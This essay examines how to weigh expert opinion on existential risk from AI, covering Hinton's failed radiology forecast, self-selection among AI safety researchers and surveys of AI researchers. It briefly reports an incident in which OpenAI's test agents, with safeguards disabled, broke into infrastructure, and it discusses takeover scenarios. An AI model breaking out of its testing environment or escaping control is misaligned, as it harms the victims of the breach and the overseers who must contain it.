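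Cantrill thinks this analysis deserves considerably more weight than forecasts from AI developers. But if biologists conclude that a machine would need a certain skill to make a deadly virus, someone still has to judge whether machines will acquire it, and a machine-learning scientist is better placed to do that than a biologist. The list of experts also includes no specialists in cybersecurity or in how governments behave in a crisis.

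The Hugging Face attack illustrates how much other fields matter. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) concludes that companies can prevent such incidents with known security practices. This makes the attack look less like the work of an unstoppable machine, but the company still made basic mistakes while testing very capable systems. Security engineers and people who study accidents in organisations are probably better judges of how often such mistakes will happen than an inventor of neural networks is.

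### Hinton and the radiologists

Cantrill's main example is a forecast Hinton made on stage in Toronto in 2016. Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than them. Inside Story quotes more of what he said, including the qualification "It might be ten years". So Cantrill exaggerates when he says Hinton predicted that radiology would cease to exist by 2021.

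The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected, although Hinton was sitting with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. The agreement of two more computer scientists added little, because none of the three was an expert on what radiologists do.

Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. An economist who studies physicians' labour markets estimates that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since the forecast, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, rose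 from about 260 to over 400, even though its radiology department uses more than 250 AI models.

Radiologists kept their jobs for several reasons. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most of the AI models look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover an ordinary day. Diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes to work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Private insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients. AI has also helped make scans cheaper, so doctors order more.

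Gans divides Hinton's statement into a prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, and a prescription, that medical schools and hospitals should stop training radiologists. He considers the prediction within Hinton's expertise and the prescription outside it. Gans and his co-authors had looked into what radiologists do for a book on the economics of AI, and they listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term. They came closer to the truth than Hinton did, though Gans is judging his own forecast and admits to gloating.

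This division slightly overstates Hinton's accuracy, because his prediction was also too early. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had overestimated how fast the technology would develop, but had been right about the direction. Hospitals were lucky to ignore his advice to stop training radiologists. A residency takes five or six years, so if they had stopped taking trainees in 2016, there would have been no new radiologists by about 2022, in the middle of a period when caseloads rose by 25%. But a physician writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

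The episode is good evidence that a pioneer can be certain and wrong about his own technology. It also shows how easily an engineer can go from predicting what a machine will be able to do to predicting what society will do with it. People who warn of extinction often make a similar jump from "AI will be able to outthink us" to "AI will take over", and outsiders should ask them to explain the steps in between.

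The episode doesn't show that Hinton is wrong about extinction. Critics picked this forecast because it failed so publicly, and a single forecast is too little to judge his record by. Hinton also worked on neural networks for decades while many of his colleagues thought they were a dead end, and he was right. His claim about extinction is also more cautious than the forecast, which he called "completely obvious". When Newsnight asked him about a colleague's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, he called it "not unreasonable".

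The licences and payment rules that protected radiologists might not protect humanity. They restrain hospitals that want to stay within the law, and similar rules might stop companies from giving dangerous powers to an AI system. But they would do little to stop a system that had already escaped its developer's control. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who supplied the 10% figure, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but only if AI does not reach artificial general intelligence, which people who fear extinction mostly expect it to do.

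### Builders who are not alarmed

Many AI builders reject the warnings, so the third premise supports the argument only if outsiders ignore those builders. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks extinction is unlikely. Anyone who treats Hinton's achievements as a reason to worry should also treat LeCun's as a reason to worry less. Andrew Ng, another well-known machine-learning scientist, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that AI takeover scenarios are based more on science fiction than on science. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he puts the danger on a par with the chance of aliens landing tomorrow.

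One way to break the tie is to ask which side has the more eminent scientists. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald uses an online poll of a few experts. He counts ten of them as specialists in AI, of whom eight thought an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely. He then compares the two sides by citations and h-index, and the sceptics score much higher on both. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.) LeCun, a sceptic, has 293,633 citations and an h-index of 140. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did not take part in the poll but whom MacDonald adds to the alarmed side, has 1,021 citations and an h-index of 13.

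The totals depend almost entirely on who is in the sample. LeCun accounts for about 87% of the citations on the sceptics' side. Hinton has more citations than LeCun, so adding him to the other side would reverse the result without adding any evidence about AI. Researchers cite a paper because they use its methods or results, and LeCun's most cited papers, which are on subjects such as image recognition, don't test his judgement about extinction.

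Some of the reasons the eminent sceptics gave have also aged badly. Yingxu Wang, who has the highest h-index on MacDonald's list after LeCun, wrote that professionally designed AI systems are constrained by a protective layer of software that they may not access or change. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Scott Fahlman, also highly cited, wrote that the exciting advances were in recognising patterns, not in planning or general knowledge. AI models have since become much better at both. Fahlman's forecast that no AI system will be able to take over in the next couple of decades may still prove correct. But he and Wang misjudged the technology itself, the subject on which their citations should have been the best evidence of expertise.

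Sceptics also make claims outside their fields. Huang, an engineer and executive whose company sells the chips that AI developers need, told Klein that existing rules, such as product liability law, can hold those developers to account. This legal claim is sensible for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where a victim can sue, but nobody could sue after an extinction. Huang is persuasive when he says that the pessimists about radiology confused the task of reading scans with the whole job, but he said it in 2026, when the outcome was already known.

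Kaplan's case depends heavily on the claim that people fear AI because films and novels have shown them murderous machines for years. This may be true, but people can get an idea from a film and still be right. He also accepts that biological warfare is a real existential risk. Whether AI would make biological weapons easier to build is a question for biologists and AI researchers together, and a career in AI business isn't enough to answer it.

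### The argument in the press

In the autumn of 2026, the science writer Philip Ball objected in Prospect that journalists had shown little interest in where warnings about AI came from and had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argued that news organisations treat people from the industry as authorities whether they promise paradise or predict extinction, because both stories make the technology sound immensely powerful. She said they ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

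Ball is as hard on Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, as he is on Hinton. He criticizes Hassabis for saying that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and points out that drug developers find the claim absurd. But neither Ball nor Bender counts how often reporters quote each kind of expert, so it's hard to know how lopsided the coverage was.

Ball also relies on authority when he cites cognitive scientists against Hinton on whether today's AI is conscious. That is reasonable, since they study consciousness and Hinton does not. But their view has little bearing on extinction, because a machine could do enormous damage without being conscious. A line printed above his article in The New World contains the stronger claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Establishing that would require comparing the past forecasts of insiders and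 outsiders on the same questions.

The best-known exchange of the autumn was between two outsiders. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030. Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has doubted such stories for years. In September Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" and gave his reasons.

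Pinker had argued that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied in an open letter of his own that nobody needs a perfect definition of size to know that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test, from grammar to software engineering. This is decent evidence that models tend to improve at many things together, but it doesn't show that the improvement will continue far beyond human ability, or what a much more capable system would do.

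Alexander then quoted doubts Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how much better language models would get. Each time, the next models improved a great deal. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, describes him as admitting that he underestimated how capable the models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander chose the examples, but he clearly has the better record on near-term AI progress.

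His own most famous forecast is still unresolved. In November, Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the year the forecast's authors had called most likely was only six weeks away. This weakens the forecast less than it seems to, because the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, and the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

Pinker's training in psychology is relevant to one step in the argument, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Psychologists know a good deal about dominance in people and other animals. But Bostrom's argument about machines acquiring resources doesn't depend on any such desire. Researchers have to test trained AI systems to find out whether they behave as he expects.

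### Which experts for which part?

No group has the training to answer every part of the question.

| Group | What its members can best answer | What their training leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning scientists | How AI systems learn, and what the next ones may be able to do | How companies, armies and governments will use or restrain them |
| Safety researchers | Whether particular models cheat, deceive or resist control, and which safeguards work | Whether test results carry over to far more capable systems |
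| Self-taught theorists | Whether an argument hangs together, and which possibilities others have overlooked | Experiments or practice that would expose a false premise |
| Forecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into consistent probabilities | The technical facts, and any feedback on events without precedent |
| Specialists in computer security, biology and weapons | Whether a given route to mass harm would work, and what defences exist | How capable AI will become |
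| Scholars of economics, politics and social harm | How institutions adopt, misuse and regulate technology, and who suffers | Whether a technical failure is likely |

Many people belong to more than one group. Alex Turner has a doctorate in alignment and worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, but he first made his name on the same online forum as many self-taught theorists. In Shapira's interview *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, although he believes technical alignment research is going better than expected. He resigned over Google's AI contract with the Pentagon. His research qualifies him to say whether machines will tend to seek power, but it gives him no special insight into whether armies will misuse them, and an overall estimate like his depends on both.

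Scholars of social harm can overreach in the same way. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that if governments build regulations around "a future fantasy" they will lose sight of where the real power lies. He is well qualified to say how a badly aimed law wastes a government's attention, but calling the danger a fantasy is a technical judgement that needs support from machine-learning scientists and safety researchers.

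A committee could make good use of all these people by asking each of them about their own part of the question. Biologists could describe what a machine would need to do to help make a deadly virus. AI developers could then show how close their unreleased models come to doing this, and let outside specialists check. The developers' alarm is a good reason to ask for those results.

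## How does self-selection change what the experts say?

Even if a committee asks every expert about her own field, it hears only from people who entered that field, stayed in it and were invited. Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to join a group or answer a survey, and those who do differ from those who don't. Funders and employers then choose which of these people to support, and journalists and officials choose which to quote. If opinions about the risk influence any of these decisions, the experts the public hears from will differ from equally well-informed people it never hears from.

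### From choosing a career to being quoted

People who think AI has a one in two chance of causing an existential catastrophe probably choose to work on that risk more often than people who think the chance is one in a thousand.

In an online thread about estimates of existential risk, one member of the AI safety community guessed that the strongest bias came from who makes such estimates at all. People who work on the risk care enough to produce a number, while many others have never formed even a rough guess. Readers ignore those others for having spent little time on the subject. But some people may have spent little time on it because they think the risk is low, so ignoring them may partly select for experts who think the risk is high.

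The commenter was replying to someone who paid attention only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and who knew of no such person with a risk estimate below about 10%. He compared this with tax policy. He cared more about the long-term future than about taxes, so he had never shown that he could reason well about taxes, and a tax enthusiast could have dismissed his priorities for that reason. He also listed several serious thinkers whose estimates seemed to be under 10%. He still gave specialists more weight than other people, and he didn't think anyone needed to change their estimate massively.

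Funders then decide which newcomers can afford to continue, and a handful of donors supply much of the money. Employers select too. Axios' *Scoop*, a report from August 2026, describes the culture interview that every candidate at Anthropic has to take. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the stock question was new, although posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were already getting it in 2025. One poster wrote that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

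If the answers affect who gets hired, the question favours people who take the danger seriously, or who can sound as if they do. Some candidates for jobs at top AI companies pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Because the question is about values, an applicant who puts the risk at 1% could answer it as well as one who puts it at 50%. Axios relied mostly on anonymous sources and gave no figures for how many people fail the interview. The Axios story is good evidence that Anthropic tries to select for attitudes to safety, but it can't show how much this changes the average opinion of its staff.

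Staff at different developers may well hold different views. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). If he is right, a reporter who asked staff about the risk would hear different answers at each company. The difference could come from whom each company hires or from what employees learn from their colleagues after they join.

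People also move between the organisations that do the selecting. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the funder, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Such moves are normal in a small profession, but they mean that one organisation's hiring decisions can shape another's staff.

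Self-selection continues after people join the field. A safety researcher who comes to think the risk is tiny has less reason to stay, particularly if she could earn more elsewhere. When she leaves, the field's average risk estimate rises, even if none of the remaining researchers have changed their minds.

Newspapers and legislatures then hear from only some of the people who remain. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that computer scientists were the largest group among academics who wrote opinion articles about AI in the Swedish press, but that none of them wrote about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the articles on that subject. Readers could have concluded that computer scientists weren't worried about long-term risk, when they may have preferred to write about something else.

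An American senator could have formed the opposite impression from the witnesses at hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses at the second were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Nobody who dismisses the risk testified at that hearing. Leach is more concerned that so many witnesses came from the technology industry. In one passage she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere she says that 21 people testified, so the exact share is uncertain.

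### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people all know the same facts about AI and differ only in how they judge them. The made-up numbers below show how many people hold each view, how likely each person is to enter the field, and how many do.

| Estimate of the risk | People | Chance of entering | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 1% | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 200 | 20% | 40 |
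| 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 109 |

Among all 1,000 people, the mean estimate is 7.3% and the median is 1%. Among the 109 who enter the field, the median is 10% and the mean is

$$\frac{4\times 0.1+15\times 1+40\times 10+50\times 50}{109}=26.7\%$$

A journalist who surveyed "the experts" would report a risk more than three times as high as the average estimate in the wider group those experts came from, even though nobody had learned anything new or changed their mind.

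If the journalist knew the entry probabilities, she could undo the effect by weighting each entrant by one divided by that person's chance of entering. Each of the four sceptics had a 1% chance of entering, so each stands for 100 people. Each of the 50 most alarmed had a 50% chance, so each stands for two. The weighted mean is

$$\frac{400\times 0.1+300\times 1+200\times 10+100\times 50}{1000}=7.3\%$$

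which is the mean of the original 1,000.

Nobody knows the real entry probabilities for AI safety, and the method is sensitive to them. If the journalist believed that the sceptics' chance of entering was 2% instead of 1%, she would count the four who entered as 200 people and get a mean of about 9%. She would get the same answer if she had the right probability but only two sceptics happened to enter. If people who put the risk at zero never enter, weighting can't correct for their absence, because the sample includes none of them.

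### When the worry comes from knowledge

Epidemiologists worry about pandemics more than most people do, partly because they know how diseases spread. No sensible government would adjust their warnings to match the average citizen's opinion. Defenders of the AI safety community can argue that its members also worry partly because of what they know. A student might read the arguments for AI risk, look hard for a flaw, fail to find one and change her career plans. Reweighting estimates like hers to correct for self-selection would then discard what she had learned.

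The invented example excludes this possibility by assuming that everyone knows the same facts. Suppose instead that 109 people enter the field for reasons unrelated to their opinions, with a mean estimate of 7.3%. After studying the evidence for five years, 50 of them put the risk at 50%, 40 at 10%, 15 at 1% and 4 at 0.1%. A survey of them would produce the same answers as in the invented example. Reweighting those answers would return the mean to 7.3% and remove the effect of the five years of study.

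*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for the defenders. In its survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

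But worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (Bostrom's argument about machines acquiring resources) and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

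Philosophy has a similar puzzle. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 70% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but about 69% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. An atheist will say this is because believers choose the subject, while a believer can answer that the specialists know the arguments best. Anyone who attributes specialists' views to self-selection in the philosophy of religion but to knowledge of the arguments in AI safety, or the reverse, should be able to say how the two fields differ.

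### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn a lot by recording people's views before they study a subject. Economists have done something like this with their own students, who tend to be less generous than others. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used University of Washington records to track students' donations to social programmes and the economics courses they took. Economics majors gave less than other students, and their training didn't explain the difference, so this was a selection effect. The courses did seem to reduce giving among students who took some economics but majored in something else.

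A similar study of AI safety would ask a large group of students to estimate the risk before they had read about it, and then follow all of them, including those who lost interest. If the future specialists were already unusually worried at the start, selection would explain much of their later opinion. If they started with typical views and became more worried, something in their training must have changed them. It might be the evidence, a one-sided reading list, or a wish to agree with their new colleagues. To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign half of a group to read the best arguments from both sides and the other half to read something unrelated.

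The existing studies fall well short of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

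Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience answered on the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates, but the book's title must also have attracted people who were already worried. The audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it, a change much smaller than the initial gap between the audience and the researchers.

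Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. This suggests that newcomers can become more worried when they hear the arguments, which supports the reply that experts worry because of what they know. But the study had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. It also can't show that the newcomers became better informed, because an equally skilled sceptic might have lowered their estimates.

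Kestin and Soares also found no significant relationship between people's familiarity with the subject and how worried they were before the talk. If studying the risk makes people more worried, the attendees who had read most should have arrived with the highest estimates. But self-selection could hide this pattern, because people who know little about AI risk and still attend a talk on it may be unusually worried.

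Field's survey included a randomised experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Russell. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too short to stand in for years of study.

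The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which it paid participants for persuading one another. Few changed their views, even after long arguments, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't obviously make nuclear war seem more likely, so part of the disagreement may come from people's general outlook. Alternatively, some forecasters may have expected AI to make the other dangers worse.

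### Selection can also make experts look calmer

People who think AI developers are gambling with everyone's lives may refuse to work for them, and employees who come to think so may leave. Coxon left for that reason in September 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Some people resign on principle for other reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week as Sharma because she objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

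Some people who are very worried about AI stay at the companies building it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but that this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, although he thought the risk from current models was low.

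In the invented example, suppose that all 50 people who put the risk at 50% refuse to work for AI developers and the other 59 entrants take jobs there. The mean estimate among the developers' staff would be 7.0%, close to the 7.3% of the original 1,000, but only because two large biases happen to cancel out. A survey of those employees would look representative even though it included none of the most alarmed people.

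Surveys also miss people who find the whole idea absurd. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in the early 2010s, a conference speaker told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They quote the message in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. When they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, only three answered. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander suggests that the least speculative researchers might think the question stupid and throw the survey away.

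A computer scientist who thinks extinction from AI is a silly idea gains little by writing a careful paper about it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that news and opinion pages sometimes cover the critics extensively, while academics give their arguments much less attention. A policy adviser who searched the academic literature would therefore find the case for worry in more detail than the case against, whichever was stronger. The sceptics who do write are also unusual, because they care enough to argue. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and rarely thinks about it will seldom join the debate.

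Self-selection can also affect the groups used for comparison. General forecasters, who tend to give lower estimates than AI safety specialists, may not be neutral judges, because a forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may move into AI safety. The forecasters who remain will then be less worried on average than the group was before.

### Why 109 voices can count for less than one

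Statisticians have a way to measure how much a self-selected group reveals about the population it came from. The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate of the population's average. *Missing data as data*, which applies the idea to crowdsourced health data, gives a formula that reduces to

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

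where *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the sample and the thing measured. In the invented example, *f* is 0.109 and *ρ* is about 0.46, so the effective sample size is about 0.6. The average of all 109 entrants is therefore a worse guide to the average opinion of the 1,000 than a single person picked at random. The entrants' mean is 19.4 percentage points too high, whereas one random person's estimate would typically be off by 14.7 points (measured as the root mean square error).

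Adding more people doesn't solve the problem if they enter the field in the same way. If the original population were 10,000 instead of 1,000, there would be 1,090 entrants, and their mean would still be 26.7%. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey drew a median of 25,000 responses, and the smaller, more carefully designed one drew 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37% on average and the smaller one by 14%, even though the researchers had weighted the larger one to correct for known differences between respondents and the population. Weighting AI experts by age, sex and country would have the same limitation, because people who match on all three can still differ greatly in how much they worry about AI.

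These calculations concern the average opinion of a population, which could itself be wrong about AI. Goldman's warning about the guru and his followers is more useful for judging the risk itself. If an organisation hired only people who already believed that AI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, its hundredth employee would agree with the other 99 whether or not they were right, so his agreement would add no evidence. The same would be true if it hired only people who dismissed the risk. Real employers are less strict, so agreement among their staff is still some evidence.

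An expert's opinion counts for more when she joined the field for another reason and changed her mind because of what she found. A machine-learning engineer who expected to find the warnings foolish and then became worried adds more to the case for alarm than a recruit who arrived worried. Likewise, a safety researcher who lowered her estimate of the risk after years of work adds more to the case for calm than a critic who never took the idea seriously. Both sides like to publicise their converts, so anyone using these cases as evidence would need to count changes of mind in both directions.

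## What do surveys find when the experts are chosen in different ways?

Published estimates of existential risk from AI range from about 0.1% to 20% among groups with some claim to expertise. The spread comes partly from whom the researchers asked and partly from what they asked. The studies most useful for separating the two changed only the respondents or only the question.

### Where the 10% figure comes from

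AI Impacts, a research organisation focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

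The general question asks for the probability of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

The general question sets no deadline, so one person may be thinking of 2040 and another of the year 3000. It also covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and a researcher could reasonably count a future in which people survive indefinitely under the control of machines as disempowerment. The median is therefore not an estimate of the chance that everyone will die, let alone soon.

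The answers also varied widely around the median. The writer Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, because about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which most people would consider alarming for any other technology.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and 1,321 answered the general question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round's questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The median doubled between the last two rounds, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round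 numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their minds. The mean suggests that researchers had become only slightly more worried.

Answers to other questions in the survey varied widely with the wording, which is a reason to be careful with all of its figures. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. It's hard to see why automating every job would take 56 years longer than automating every task, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. Wording also affected answers to the risk question, though less dramatically.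 In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question.

### The researchers who didn't reply

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If *r* is the response rate, the error in the average is

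$$\text{bias}=(1-r)\times(\text{mean of those who answered}-\text{mean of those who did not})$$

If the researchers who didn't respond would have given a mean of 10% instead of 18.3%, a response rate of 10% would produce a bias of 0.9 × 8.3, or about 7.5 points. The true mean for everyone invited would then be about 10.8%. If the researchers who didn't respond held the same views as those who did, there would be no bias, however low the response rate.

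The survey alone can't rule out very large errors. About 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share could be anywhere from under 4%, if everyone else on the mailing list would have given less, to about 96%, if everyone else would have given more, though nobody believes either extreme. The error depends on why people didn't respond. Researchers who ignore the email because they have a deadline don't bias the average, but those who ignore it because they think the subject is silly make the field look more alarmed than it is.

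Some people are missing from the survey because they were never invited. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI developers, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it used to compile its list. It isn't obvious how this skews the result, since staff at some developers are very worried and staff at others are not.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round and linked the subject to effective altruism's growing focus on AI as an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published before the latest results, the survey's leader argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. AI Impacts' interest in existential risk is a fair reason to check how it wrote the questions and the invitation. But the low response rate is a weak argument against this survey in particular,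 because surveys by its critics have response rates at least as low.

Even a perfect response rate wouldn't settle the matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models learned from human writing, which probably includes a good deal of commentary on these surveys, so their agreement with the researchers adds very little, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru.

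### Asking what worries people most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that asking for probabilities is the wrong approach. They say that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its question leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

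The survey team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who wrote AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open for a month in the summer of 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The stated response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses come to only 4.3% of the people invited.

Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the AI safety community's concentration on speculative risks. But the 3% figure depends partly on how they sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" separately, and another 4% of respondents mentioned it. A researcher who worries about losing control of AI systems may well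 be worried about a catastrophe, even if she doesn't use the word "existential".

The 3% and AI Impacts' 10% seem to conflict mostly because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can give existential risk a 10% probability and still worry more about other harms. When AI Impacts asked its own respondents about particular scenarios over the next thirty years, the ranking was much like the one in London. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI's spreading of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals or AI that causes a disaster. So researchers in both samples ranked existential risk well below other worries, but many of them still give it a substantial probability when asked for a number.

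Researchers can also be optimistic about AI and still estimate the risk as high. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In its latest round, AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a pace faster than now and 34% a slower one.

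The London survey is open to the same doubts as the other one. Jack Stilgoe, one of its co-authors, is a critic of the extinction warnings, and the survey was largely about social questions such as who bears responsibility for AI. Researchers who enjoy discussing social effects may have been more willing to complete it, as researchers who worry about extinction may have been with the other survey.

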